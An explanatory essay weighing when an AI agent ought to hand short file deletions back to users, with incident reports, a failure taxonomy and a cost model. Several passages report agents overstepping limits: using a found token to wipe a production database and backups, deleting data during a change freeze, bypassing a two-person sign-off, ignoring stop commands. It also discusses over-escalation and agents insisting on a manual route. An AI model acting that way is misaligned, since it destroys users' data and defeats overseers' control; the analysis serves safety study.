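# When an AI agent should decline a task the user could do more safely by hand

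## What it means for an agent to hand a task back

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a mail account. People use agents for programming projects that run for hours and for small chores on their own computers. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete the old installers from a Downloads folder, which are files that set up programs and mostly just take up space afterwards. The user could do this in about thirty seconds by sorting the folder by file type, selecting the installers and pressing delete. The agent could probably do it without trouble too, but if it picks the wrong files, the user may lose a signed lease or the only copy of some photographs.

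The agent could do the job, or it could tell the user that this chore is quick and safer to do by hand, and explain how. Whether agents should ever hand a task back this way, and how firmly, depends on some distinctions that are easy to miss.

### How an agent acts on files

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines agents as compound software systems that contain one or more AI models and take actions in an environment. In the Downloads case, the environment is the user's computer. The model produces only text. Some of that text is tool calls, which are structured requests to run a named function on particular inputs, such as a request to list a certain folder or delete a certain file. The surrounding software runs the function and returns the result to the model, which writes its next call.

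Roughly, one call lists the folder, the model works out which names look like old installers, and further calls delete them. Most of the risk is in the second step, because the user said only "old installers". The user didn't say whether a disk image from last week counts as old, and a compressed archive with a meaningless name could hold a program or three years of tax records. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, describe delegation as a transfer of the authority to execute a task, and they regard some discretion as unavoidable because people delegate in short, under-specified sentences. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) makes the same point about files. A person ordinarily controls what happens to the file system directly, whereas the paper describes agents that run with the user's privileges and decide for themselves which files to open or change.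 Unless something restricts the agent, it can delete whatever the user can delete.

Developers restrict what agents can do. In Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, users can write rules that allow a tool, require the program to ask before using it, or deny it altogether. The program checks the deny rules first and enforces all the rules itself, so the wording of a user's request can't loosen them. By default, OpenAI's Codex agent can write only inside the active workspace, the folder the user has opened for the job. It asks before editing files anywhere else, which would normally include Downloads. Anthropic also offers an "auto mode" that skips routine prompts and instead uses a classifier, a program that sorts tool calls and blocks the irreversible or destructive ones.

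Permission to take an action doesn't settle whether an agent should propose it. A user who enables deletion hasn't, by doing so, decided that the agent is the best one to do the deleting.

### What makes an action destructive

A destructive action deletes, overwrites or otherwise loses something the user may want back. Saving a new version over the old one can be just as bad as deleting it, and so can moving a file into a folder that already holds another of the same name. Even a task that sounds harmless can lead to a destructive action, as in Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*.

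The Model Context Protocol (2026), an open standard that Anthropic introduced for connecting language models to outside software, lets tool-makers label a tool as read-only or, if it changes things, as destructive or merely additive. An unlabelled tool counts as potentially destructive. In the maintainers' example, which is close to the Downloads case, a user asks an agent to clean up old files, the agent selects a deletion tool, and the program shows a dialog listing the files before deleting any. The maintainers also warn that the labels are only hints, since a tool-maker can mark a tool read-only and still have it delete files. The labels also suit a command line poorly, because the same tool can list a folder or empty it.

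Not every action that changes something is destructive. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that tests whether agents know when not to act. It classes 176 of the benchmark's 541 simulated tools as "commit", meaning that they alter the state of the world. Creating a calendar entry would belong in that class, but it destroys nothing.

Whether a deletion can be undone depends partly on the tool used. File managers usually move deleted files to a trash folder, where they stay until somebody empties it, but the standard delete command in a terminal skips the trash. The same fourteen files may therefore be recoverable if the user deletes them in a file manager and gone if the agent deletes them from a terminal, even when both make the same mistake about which files to remove. Because this difference comes from the tools rather than from who is more careful, an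 agent that can use the trash has less reason to hand the task back.

The user also sees more along the way when doing the task by hand. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) argue in *Designing for Doubt* that a reader can notice a chatbot's wrong answer and discard it, but a record deleted by an agent stays deleted. They add that an agent typically proceeds silently, without recording what it did not know or giving anyone a chance to step in. Someone who clears the folder by hand has the file names highlighted on the screen before pressing the key, though they may not read them.

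### Refusing, declining, confirming and handing back

Four replies to the Downloads request can look alike because the agent doesn't delete the files in any of them, but its reasons are quite different.

An agent may refuse a task because it would harm others, for example if the folder belongs to a colleague and the user wants to destroy evidence. The problem is then the outcome, which a more skilful agent would only bring about more reliably. It would also make no sense for the agent to explain how to do the task by hand. If an agent would willingly give the user those instructions, it is probably not objecting to the task itself.

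When an agent declines a task because it may botch the job, the request is harmless and the doubt is about the agent itself. Liu and colleagues study something close to this, which they call agentic abstention and distinguish from refusing malicious requests. Their term covers refusing, asking for clarification or otherwise withholding a critical action when the result would be incorrect, harmful or unsupported by the information the agent has. In one of their examples, a user wants a flight cancelled and a window seat booked on the next departure. Several models cancelled the flight before finding a problem with the rebooking.

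Declining a task, as used here, means only leaving it undone, whether or not the agent says anything useful about how else to do it. Liu and colleagues found that in 17.8 percent of runs on tasks that called for abstention, the agents held back from the action without clearly telling the user. The researchers scored those runs as failures. A user could close the laptop believing the installers were gone, which is less harmful than a lost lease but still unhelpful.

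In a confirmation request, the agent intends to do the task but pauses for the user to approve a stated action. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian call a careful version of this a "commitment pause", in which the agent prepares everything, states exactly what it will change and asks before going ahead. They distinguish it from a generic "are you sure" because the user should be approving something concrete. For the Downloads folder, the agent would list the files, which lets the user catch a wrong choice. The list helps less with a mistake in execution, such as a command that affects files not on the list. In a confirmation request the agent asks for consent, whereas in a clarifying question it asks for information it lacks, such as how old a file must be to count as "old".

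An agent hands a task back when it returns the task, or one step of it, to the user with a reason and instructions for the manual route, which is how the user could do it by hand, usually in a graphical program. In the running example, the agent might report that it has found fourteen installers, that its delete command would bypass the trash, and that the user can remove them by sorting the Downloads folder by type and selecting the ones on the list. Here the agent has done the searching and returned only the deletion, but it could also have returned the whole task at the start.

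Existing proposals come close to this. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian describe a "handoff" in which the agent tells a person what it attempted, which condition it could not meet and what the person must now decide. They reserve it for cases that neither a question nor a limited check can resolve. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) likewise treats abstaining, asking a quick question mid-task and handing work over as separate acts. An agent that abstains gives a category of reason, such as insufficient evidence or a conflict of policies, and the matter goes to a suitable human.

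In these schemes, a person takes over because something has blocked the work. In the Downloads case, there may be nothing blocking it once the user has explained what "old" means. The user has named the folder and authorised the deletion, and the agent has a working tool. The eight situations in which Liu and colleagues want an agent to abstain include missing information, conflicting constraints, failing tools and risks that emerge partway through a task. "High stakes" is the closest to the Downloads case, but none of the eight depends on whether the user has an easy alternative, which is the consideration at issue here.

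### The question, and the tasks it concerns

When a user asks an agent to do a short, destructive task that the user could easily do by hand, should the agent consider the ease and safety of the manual route when deciding what to do? If so, should it mention that route, recommend it or insist on it?

The weakest form is to mention the manual route. The agent does the job, or offers to, and adds a sentence saying the user could do it by hand. An agent that advises recommends the manual route but still does the work if the user would rather not. An agent that insists declines the job, so the user must do it by hand or leave the installers where they are. Insisting differs in kind from the other two because it takes an option away from the user.

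Users can already keep work for themselves. Feng and colleagues classify agents by the user's role, and at the "collaborator" level the user may decide which tasks to handle personally and may take over the agent's work at any time. Handing a task back is different because the agent has to initiate it, which agents may be poorly placed to do. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, suggest that agents may be reluctant to challenge or reject a request, partly because of sycophancy, the tendency of language models to go along with what people seem to want. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian trace a similar "compliance bias" to the way developers test agents, since most scoring schemes give full credit for a lucky guess and may give none for a sensible pause.

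The tasks in question have to be short, destructive and easy to do by hand. Tomašev and colleagues propose a "complexity floor" for delegation, below which negotiating, specifying and verifying a handover can take more effort than the task is worth. But they apply it to tasks that are low in criticality as well as short and certain. Clearing a Downloads folder is short, but whether it is critical depends on what else is in there, so a rule that small jobs need little care may not fit it. For high-consequence work, they note that the overhead of monitoring an AI may make a human the cheaper choice, and the same could be true of a thirty-second deletion.

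How much the user gains by delegating such a small task also matters. *Delegating or Doing* (Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues, 2026) gave 73 undergraduates sixteen small tasks in a web application, such as finding and deleting a post or a user account. Students who used only the graphical interface averaged 48.2 seconds per task, those told to rely on an AI assistant as much as possible averaged 46.6, and those free to mix the two averaged 51.9. These differences were not statistically significant, though clicks fell from about ten per task to under six. The times included writing requests, waiting for the assistant and checking its results, as a fair comparison should. The study covered only one application and one lightweight model, and the group told to rely on the assistant often did not use it, so the findings may not hold for every task. Still, they make it doubtful that delegating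 a task this small saves much time, though it may save effort.

Many requests fall outside this question. Sorting nine thousand photographs by hand would take anyone too long. Repairing a damaged database takes skill, and a user who tries it by hand will probably do worse than the agent. Other jobs are easy for most people but impossible for a particular user, who may be unable to use a mouse or may be sending instructions from a phone while the computer is at home. Telling that user to do the job by hand amounts to refusing it. Whether a task is easy therefore depends partly on the user's circumstances, which the agent often doesn't know.

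### What is in dispute

Disagreement about handing back comes down to error rates, helpfulness and the user's right to choose.

Both the agent's error rate and the user's matter when deciding whether to hand a task back. People also delete the wrong thing, and an agent that returns a chore to someone more careless than itself makes a mistake more likely. If the user is more reliable, the difference still has to be large enough to justify thirty seconds of their time.

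Handing a task back can seem unhelpful, since the user asked for a clean folder and got a set of instructions. Mittal and colleagues, who sorted complaints about agents from 163,487 Reddit posts, distinguish two failures. Under-escalation means taking a consequential or hard-to-reverse action without asking the user. Over-escalation means asking when the agent should have gone ahead, and handing back a job the agent should have done is much the same mistake. The researchers counted 276 reports of under-escalation and 81 of over-escalation, but they caution against using Reddit counts to measure how often things happen. A lost file is surely more likely to provoke a post than a needless question. One user in their collection complained of having to babysit an agent until the work took "several times longer than just doing it myself". For that user, an early suggestion to do the job by hand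 might have been the most helpful reply.

Even if everybody agreed on the numbers, users would still have the right to choose. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) reports that people judge separately how much work an AI should carry out and who should have authority over consequential decisions. Someone can want the agent to do all the deleting and still expect to decide what goes, and presumably also who does it. It is less clear how much thought people give to that decision. Dizon and colleagues expected students to use the assistant less for deletions and saw no sign of it, though they call the result inconclusive. Differences between individuals accounted for about half the variation in use. A user who never considered the risk would learn something from a sentence about the file manager. But if the user considered the risk and asked the agent anyway, an agent that insists on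 the manual route overrules a choice the user has already made.

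## How a small chore done by an agent destroys files

Many of the deletions reported in the news since late 2025 began with a small error, such as a stray character or a folder the agent mistook for another. The damage was large because an agent using a command line deletes files very differently from a person using a file manager.

### One deletion by two routes

When the user selects the fourteen old installers by hand, the file manager highlights them and usually counts them. It may ask for confirmation before it moves them to the trash. A large deletion brings up a progress window with a cancel button. If the user then spots the lease in the trash, they can drag it back out. Some file managers skip the trash for network drives and USB sticks, and people click through warnings, but even then the file manager deletes only the files the user highlighted.

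An agent at a command line describes files in a line of text instead of selecting them directly, and a program called a shell works out which places on the disk the text refers to. The shell fills in variables (named placeholders), expands abbreviations, and interprets spaces and quotation marks by rules that differ between systems. A deletion program then goes through every folder on the resulting list. The agent usually gets the result only after the command has finished.

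One wrong item in a list of folders to delete can erase a user's personal files. In December 2025, Claude Code deleted most of the files on a user's Mac, and Willison (2025) published the command that did it: `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The first three items are folders inside a project, but `~/` stands for the user's entire home folder. According to Docker's *Coding agent horror stories*, this form of the command deletes each folder and its contents without asking for confirmation. The user lost documents, family photographs and the keychain that stored the Mac's passwords, so Claude Code could no longer log in to its service. Docker sells software that isolates programs from the rest of a computer, so it has a reason to tell such stories, but its explanation of the command is standard. A person could hardly make the same mistake in a file manager, because the home folder doesn't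 appear in the project window and so can't be selected along with the project's folders.

An agent can also write a command that looks right but that the shell interprets differently. Gizmochina's *Single character in AI generated script wipes developers hard drive* (2026) relays a Reddit post by someone who asked OpenAI's Codex for a script to remove Python cache folders, which hold temporary files. The script used backslashes to mark quotation marks as part of the text, then passed the line to an older Windows command interpreter, which handles backslashes differently. This cut the folder's path to a single backslash, which in Windows means the root of the current drive. The command was set to delete silently and emptied the user's F: drive.

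### Clean-ups the user asked for

The case closest to the Downloads example comes from a forum post, *The Day I Asked AI to Clean Up My Project*. Its writer had nearly finished a web application in Antigravity, Google's programming environment with built-in agents, and wanted to remove some leftover files. "Instead of doing it manually", the writer told the agent to find and delete the unnecessary files and folders. The agent deleted the whole project directory and much else on the drive. The writer spent the rest of the day and part of the night with recovery software and got back "a significant portion", though some files were corrupted or missing.

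The writer knew how to use Git, a system that stores successive versions of a project, but had put off saving the final changes until after the clean-up. Tidying first is natural, but it meant the agent was deleting files while the newest work had no copy. The post doesn't identify the technical failure. Deleting the files by hand might not have been quick, because somebody who let agents write most of an application may need a while to work out which files it doesn't need.

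Other Antigravity users describe narrower requests that went wrong in similar ways. *CRITICAL BUG* reports that the agent misread the path of a project subfolder during a clean-up and aimed the deletion at the root of the C: drive. The computer froze as Windows lost its own files. The user blames default settings that let the agent run commands without supervision. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that deleted an entire drive partition while clearing a single project's cache. The command bypassed the recycle bin, and most attempts to recover the files failed. Finding and deleting one cache folder by hand would probably have taken about a minute.

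Wang and colleagues also describe the loss that most resembles a household chore. A user asked Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that can work with the files on a person's computer, to clean up a desktop. The user couldn't see which files the agent was removing until a folder with about fifteen years of family photographs had disappeared. The researchers don't give the technical cause or say whether the photographs were recovered. "Clean up" can mean deleting files or sorting them into folders. The owner would probably recognise a folder of family photographs at once and leave it alone, but an agent may have little more than the folder's name to go on.

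### Deletions nobody asked for

In the other well-known cases, the user wanted something harmless and the agent deleted files on the way.

In July 2026, several people reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had deleted their files while running in Codex. Slashdot described one user who lost nearly everything on a Mac and an engineer, Bruno Lemos, who lost an entire production database, the live data behind a running service. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's work on Codex, investigated "a handful of reports" (quoted in Willison, 2026). He said the model needed a temporary directory and tried to use HOME, the variable that stores the location of the user's home folder, to point to one, but then deleted the home folder by mistake.

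Sottiaux doesn't explain why the redefinition failed. It may have applied to only one command, so HOME meant the real home folder again by the time the agent cleaned up. That would explain the lost Mac files better than the lost database, which would not normally be in a home folder. Sottiaux added that the deletions most commonly happened when users had given Codex full access, without a sandbox (a restriction that confines a program to certain folders) and without automatic review of its actions. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* overstates this by changing "most commonly" to "almost always".

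OpenAI confirmed the mechanism in this case, but the only source for the September 2026 deletion is the developer's own account, in a Reddit post that has since been deleted. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer had given Claude Code eleven repair tasks on software for analysing stock options, with instructions to work on copies and leave the originals alone. The first ten went well. The last was to rebuild a test copy of the project, which the developer called the mirror.

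*«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) gives the fullest technical account. The existing script could not refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote a new one to delete the old copy first. That copy contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but lead to other places on the disk, in this case to the developer's working files. By the developer's analysis, the script followed the junctions and deleted the files they led to, instead of removing the junctions themselves. Its log recorded 55,550 deleted files, of which 7,332 belonged to the old mirror. The developer counts the other 48,218 as live project files.

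The script ran for 103 seconds, processing about 540 files a second. It had already finished when the agent told the developer to stop and read because it had broken something. The script had also damaged the project's Git history. According to InternetUA, Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had the files' contents. The developer admitted having no up-to-date copy elsewhere.

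In November 2026 William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. PC Format's *„Masz prawo być zły”* (2026) reports that he came back to a message from Claude saying it had accidentally deleted the final version of the autumn syllabus and a set of class notes from 2023, and that nobody could restore them. Claude was wrong about the recovery, because Dropbox, which synchronised the files, had kept earlier versions, and Baude restored everything from there.

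Nobody has publicly explained how a renumbering job led to a deletion. Cross (2026) points out in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* that we don't know which model was involved or how it reached Baude's files, so the cause could be a misread instruction, a bug in the tools or excessive permissions. It is also unclear how much work Baude was delegating. Changing automatic page numbers takes a minute. But Claude mentioned in its message that it had found an incorrect citation while checking pages, which suggests that the job was to update references to pages in a book, and that could take an hour or more by hand.

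Tom's Guide's *'I guessed instead of verifying'* reports that in April 2026 the company PocketOS was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, to fix a minor problem in its staging environment, a test version of its service. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, found that some credentials didn't match and decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token, which works like a password for software, in the code and used it to send the deletion request to Railway, the company that hosted the data. Wang and colleagues add that the token was meant for managing web domains but could also delete production data. The request wiped the production database and every volume-level backup in about nine seconds. Neither account reports what the company recovered.

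When Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, hadn't checked, and should have asked first. A language model asked angrily about a disaster will usually produce a plausible confession, but the confession isn't a record of how it chose the command. A log of the commands it ran is better evidence, if someone kept one. *Claude deleted my one week work!*, a post by Saw_Moe, includes an agent's own account of how a command meant for one folder removed an entire web application, and that account should be read with the same caution. The command had reportedly been running for more than sixteen minutes, whereas the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, so speed alone doesn't explain why users fail to step in.

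Agents have continued to make mistakes about the home folder since July. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that the agent mistook the home directory for a temporary backup. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes the loss to a "variable collision", which presumably means that one name stood for two different things. Models from both Anthropic and OpenAI have made this kind of mistake, so it probably doesn't come from one company's training. It may have more to do with letting a program that quickly writes commands manage its own temporary folders next to the user's real ones.

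### Which losses advice could have prevented

Nobody timed doing the chore by hand in any of the main cases, so the times below are rough guesses. They cover the chore the user had in mind, including deciding what to delete.

| Case | Did the user ask for a deletion? | Likely time by hand | What the user recovered | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antigravity project clean-up | Yes | Up to fifteen minutes or so | A significant portion, some of it damaged | The user's post only |
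| Claude Cowork desktop | Probably, though "clean up" is ambiguous | Five to ten minutes | Unclear | Summary by Wang and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 home folders | Apparently not | Unclear, as it depends on the original tasks | Unclear | Users' posts, with the mechanism confirmed by OpenAI |
| Windows junctions | No, only a rebuilt test copy | Under a minute to delete the old copy, longer to rebuild it | Apparently little, with no current copy elsewhere | The developer's account only |
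| Baude's lecture notes | No | A minute to more than an hour | Everything, through Dropbox | Baude's account and Claude's message |
| PocketOS database | No | Probably minutes to correct a credential | Unclear | The founder's account and the agent's explanation |

The user asked for a deletion only in the first two cases, so advice to do it by hand could have helped only there. The Antigravity user had considered doing it by hand and decided against it, so a sentence about the risk might have changed that decision. The desktop's owner might have sorted the files by hand if the agent had said it couldn't tell which folders mattered.

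It is hard to see what such advice would have been in the other cases. To protect Baude, Claude would have had to advise against letting it renumber pages. A rule broad enough to cover that would cover almost any work on files, and an agent that followed it would be of little use. The developer with the junctions would have learned little from a warning about the original files, because they had already told the agent to leave those files alone.

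In the September case, the agent could have stopped before deleting the old mirror and asked the developer to do that one step. But the agent apparently took the mirror for a disposable copy, and it would have needed some reason to think this deletion was more dangerous than the rest of its work. In the Codex cases, the agent was clearing up its own temporary directory, which few users would expect to be told about. Handing deletions back to the user therefore can't replace limits on what an agent can delete.

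These six cases show how deletions go wrong and say almost nothing about how often they do, which only tests can measure.

### What the user can see, stop and undo

Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University have made the broadest study of such incidents. They searched 3,754 records from two public databases of AI incidents for the names of agent products, entries tagged as agentic, and titles containing "agent" or "bot". After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates. They checked each one against its news sources and dropped 255 that didn't concern an agent, involved no actual failure, or didn't arise between an agent and the people dealing with it, which left 695.

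The researchers checked a random sample of 280 records they had passed over and found 23 that they should have included, which suggests that their search missed roughly 230 incidents in all. But each of the 23 fit an existing category, so the list of categories is probably more complete than the collection of incidents.

To build the categories, two of the researchers described what had failed in 200 incidents and grouped similar descriptions. The team then revised the groups over more than sixteen rounds. To check consistency, the two coded 139 incidents separately. Their agreement on the failure modes ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 on a statistic that corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1. They also coded each incident's autonomy as low if the user took part in each of the agent's contributions, and as high if the agent took the lead and worked alone between check-ins. There were 453 low-autonomy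 incidents and 242 high-autonomy ones.

| Stage | Failure mode | What goes wrong | Incidents | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During interaction | Unclear agent role | People don't know they are dealing with an AI, or in what role | 88 | 25 |
| During interaction | Unclear provenance | Users can't tell where information came from or whether anyone checked it | 224 | 40 |
| During interaction | Limited visibility | Users can't tell what the agent is doing, has done or plans to do | 38 | 19 |
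| During interaction | Insufficient control | Users can't easily pause, redirect or constrain the agent | 81 | 36 |
| During interaction | Boundary violation | The agent does more than the user understood they had delegated | 261 | 91 |
| When wrong | Failure goes undetected | Nobody notices an error before it affects later steps or other people | 152 | 38 |
| When wrong | No timely intervention | The failure is visible, but there is no real chance to stop it | 60 | 54 |
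| When wrong | Intervention or handoff failure | An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person fails | 42 | 17 |
| When wrong | No effective repair | People can't undo or correct the result | 42 | 20 |
| Over time | Accumulated behavioural drift | The agent moves away from its role or from what the user wants | 56 | 13 |
| Over time | Overextension of delegated authority | Permissions given for one purpose spread to others | 44 | 28 |
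| Over time | Unhealthy dependency | Users come to rely on the agent for support, judgement or supervision | 54 | 5 |

One incident can count under several modes, so the numbers add up to more than 695. The researchers draw no conclusions from the differences between the counts, because the databases reflect what the press covered. They also use "agent" broadly enough to include companion chatbots, Amazon's Alexa and Tesla's Autopilot, and only some of the incidents involve lost files.

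The deletions still fit the scheme well. Wang and colleagues use the Cowork photographs as an example of limited visibility, the PocketOS database of having no time to intervene, and the Antigravity partition of irreparable damage. Their example of a failed attempt to stop an agent is OpenClaw, which began deleting a Gmail inbox while a director of alignment at Meta watched. The director sent repeated stop commands from a phone, without effect, and had to get to a computer to end the process. By then the agent had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

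From cases like these, the researchers conclude that what a user can see, stop and undo depends heavily on how the agent is set up, not only on which model it runs. They point to how much the agent does between check-ins, whether it checks in before the step that matters, and whether the effect can be undone. They think the same model can fail differently on the same task under different settings, so a more capable model may not solve the problem.

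The incidents don't prove this directly, because no one ran the same model on the same task under two sets of settings, and the researchers are comparing news stories about different products. But the account fits what is known about the deletions. Sottiaux traced most of the Codex cases to full access without a sandbox. Antipov notes that Claude Code's built-in sandbox needs an added Linux layer to work on Windows, where the junctions case happened. The nine-second loss at PocketOS required a token that could delete production data. Baude's files survived because Dropbox kept versions that the deletion didn't reach. A better model might have avoided each mistake, but the settings determined how far it spread and whether anyone could reverse it.

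Wang and colleagues are also wary of some common safeguards. They argue that an agent weighs an instruction in a prompt against other instructions and can override it. They cite a Replit coding agent that deleted a company founder's production database during an explicit freeze on changes. An approval step helps only if it comes before the dangerous operation and the person approving it still pays attention. In one case, an Amazon agent inherited an engineer's elevated permissions and bypassed a rule that two people must sign off on changes to live systems. It then deleted and recreated an environment, taking a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours.

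Handing a deletion back to the user is a drastic change to these settings. The user can see the files before deleting them and can usually recover them from a trash folder, but has to do the deletion alone. Wang and colleagues argue that people need controls between full delegation and full manual work, including ways to set limits on an agent beforehand and to stop it partway. The ability to undo is harder to add later because it depends on what the agent's action left intact. Some file systems now keep an agent's changes reversible, but if an agent runs a permanent delete command on an ordinary disk, the user has only the backups that the command didn't reach.

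## Comparing the agent's risk with the user's effort

Sandboxes and backups limit the damage from a mistaken deletion, but they don't determine whether the agent or the user should do the deleting. Doing a chore by hand usually takes the user longer than delegating it. If the user is also less likely to delete the wrong thing, the choice depends on whether the extra safety is worth the time.

### The break-even gap

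Let *p* be the probability that the agent deletes something the user wanted to keep, and *L* the average loss from such a mistake. Let *q* be the probability of a mistake when the user does the job by hand, and *M* the average loss from it. *E* is the extra effort of doing the job by hand, measured as the value of the time and trouble it takes minus the value of the time and trouble of delegating.

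Delegating has an expected loss of *pL* and the manual route has an expected loss of *qM*. The manual route is better when the expected loss it avoids is greater than the extra effort:

*pL* − *qM* > *E*

If a mistake costs the same whoever makes it, *M* equals *L*, and dividing both sides by *L* gives:

*p* − *q* > *E* / *L*

The right-hand side is the break-even gap, the difference between the two error rates at which the manual route becomes worth its extra effort.

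In the Downloads example, suppose the user's time is worth 30 dollars an hour, and deleting the installers takes 30 seconds by hand or 10 seconds to delegate. The extra 20 seconds are worth about 17 cents. Suppose a mistake costs 5,000 dollars, perhaps because the lost lease was the user's only evidence in a dispute over rent. The break-even gap between the agent's error rate and the user's is then 17 cents divided by 5,000 dollars, or about 1 in 30,000. If the agent made this mistake once in 10,000 jobs and the user once in 20,000, the gap would be 1 in 20,000, which is larger than the break-even gap, so the user should still do the job by hand.

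| Job | Extra effort by hand | Average cost of a mistake | Break-even gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting installers, with no way to undo a mistake | 17 cents | 5,000 dollars | About 1 in 30,000 |
| The same job, if the user can undo 99 in 100 losses | 17 cents | 50 dollars | About 1 in 300 |
| A job that takes two hours by hand, with no way to undo a mistake | 60 dollars | 5,000 dollars | About 1.2 percent |
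| A two-hour job, if the user can undo 99 in 100 losses | 60 dollars | 50 dollars | None, because a mistake costs less than the work |

These inputs are invented, but some matter much more than others. Valuing the user's time at 120 dollars an hour instead of 30 only moves the first gap to 1 in 7,500. Being able to undo most losses widens the same gap a hundredfold, assuming that undoing a loss costs almost nothing and that the user notices it in time. A user who doesn't look for a deleted lease until moving out, for example, may find that the trash was emptied months ago.

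The cost of a mistake can also depend on who makes it. Suppose the file manager moves files to the trash, where the user can recover 99 in 100 mistaken deletions, while the agent's delete command erases them permanently. A mistake then costs 50 dollars on average when the user makes it and 5,000 dollars when the agent does. Even if both make mistakes equally often, doing the task by hand is better once that rate exceeds about 1 in 30,000.

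The agent's choice differs slightly from the user's, because the agent can only give advice after the user has already spent 10 seconds typing the request. If the user then spends 5 seconds reading the advice and 30 doing the job, the manual route takes another 35 seconds, worth about 29 cents, and the gap widens to about 1 in 17,000. But the advice may save time later, because a user who has learned the manual route can skip the request.

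The time saved by delegating may be less than 20 seconds. In the experiment by Dizon and colleagues, students told to rely on the assistant averaged only 1.6 seconds less per task than those working by hand, a difference that could be due to chance. At 30 dollars an hour, 1.6 seconds are worth just over a cent, which would put the gap near 1 in 375,000. Delegating can save effort as well as time. The students told to rely on the assistant moved between pages less, and some people would gladly pay a dollar to avoid a dull chore. For them, the gap would be 1 in 5,000.

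### Asking for approval first

The agent could also list the files and ask before deleting them. A confirmation request costs the user some attention, worth *c*, and lets the user catch a share *k* of the agent's mistakes. Compared with a delegated job that goes well, the expected extra costs are:

- *pL* if the agent acts without asking
- *c* + (1 − *k*)*pL* if it asks first
- *E* + *qL* if the user does the job by hand

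Asking is better than acting when *kpL*, the expected harm from the mistakes the user would catch, is greater than *c*, the attention the user spends. Asking is better than having the user do the task by hand when that attention and the expected harm from the remaining mistakes add up to less than the user's time and the expected harm from the user's own mistakes.

Suppose reading the list takes 5 seconds, worth about 4 cents, the user catches 80 percent of the agent's mistakes, and the user would make a 5,000-dollar mistake by hand once in 10,000 jobs. The agent should then act without asking if its own error rate is below about 1 in 96,000, ask if the rate is between that and 1 in 1,600, and hand the job back if the rate is higher. If it couldn't ask, it should hand the job back at any error rate above 1 in 7,500. A quick and effective check therefore makes handing the job back worthwhile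 much less often.

A confirmation request can be the best of the three options only if *c* is less than *k*(*E* + *qL*). A user who takes 25 seconds to read the list and catches three in ten mistakes narrowly fails this test. That user should either let the agent proceed without confirmation or do the job by hand, depending on how reliable the agent is.

Checking the list doesn't help the user catch a command that also deletes files not on it. If half the agent's mistakes were like this, the user in this example would catch 40 percent of all mistakes instead of 80, and handing the task back would become the best choice at a risk of about 1 in 4,800. An agent whose mistakes come mostly from badly written commands has more reason to leave the deletion to the user, even if it is good at finding the right files.

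The value of a user's attention is hard to measure. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) adds extra penalties for questions that are demanding or poorly justified, such as asking a shopper for a price that is already on the product page. It then weights the total by how much of the result's value the user would give up to avoid one unit of attention, and subtracts it from that value. By this measure, a list of fourteen readable file names demands less of the user than fourteen separate questions.

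*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this three-way choice more fully. In the model, a worker can do a task by hand, delegate it to an AI, or delegate it and check the result. More checking finds more errors, but with diminishing returns. When the worker finds an error, they redo the task, which takes time and may fail again. The calculation above leaves out both that time and the risk of another failure, so it slightly overstates the value of confirmation requests.

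Huang and colleagues prove that the worker's best choice switches abruptly. For a given amount of checking, the worker's expected benefit rises or falls linearly with the probability of delegating, so it is best to delegate either always or never. A slight improvement in someone's ability to check can therefore move them from doing all of a task by hand to delegating all of it. An agent that follows the rule would likewise switch from acting to handing the task back at a particular error rate. Close to that rate, the two options are worth almost the same to the user, so a small misjudgement makes little difference to the user.

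Data from a clinician reading 38 chest X-ray cases illustrate the model. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on all fourteen possible findings in 44.7 percent of cases. The AI alone did so in 36.8 percent, and the clinician with the AI's output in 39.5 percent. The clinician took 172.5 seconds per case alone and 116.8 with the AI. Fitting the model to these figures implies that the clinician spent 107 seconds per case checking and caught only about 9 percent of the AI's errors.

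For this clinician, checking is never the best option. If avoiding a wrong reading is worth less than about 36 minutes of the clinician's time, accepting the AI's answer is best, and if it is worth more, the clinician should work alone. The accuracies differ by three cases at most, and Huang and colleagues offer the exercise as an illustration, not a test of the model. But it shows how a check can take most of the time needed to do the job and still catch very few errors. Reading a list of installers is much easier than reading an X-ray, though reading a list of four hundred cryptically named archives may not be.

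### Horvitz, Chow and learning to defer

The rule for handing a task back to the user adapts older work on when a program should act and when it should leave a decision to a person. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, a 1999 paper by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, describes a program called LookOut. It read the email a user had just opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on that probability, LookOut opened the calendar and filled in an appointment, asked whether the user wanted help, or did nothing.

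Horvitz chooses whichever option has the highest expected value. Let *H* be the harm of acting when the user doesn't want help, and *B* the benefit of acting when they do. Acting has a higher expected value than doing nothing when the probability that the user wants help is above *H* / (*H* + *B*). Unwanted help does more harm to someone who is concentrating on other work, so LookOut should require a higher probability before acting. Someone in a hurry loses more if help doesn't arrive, so the threshold should be lower for them.

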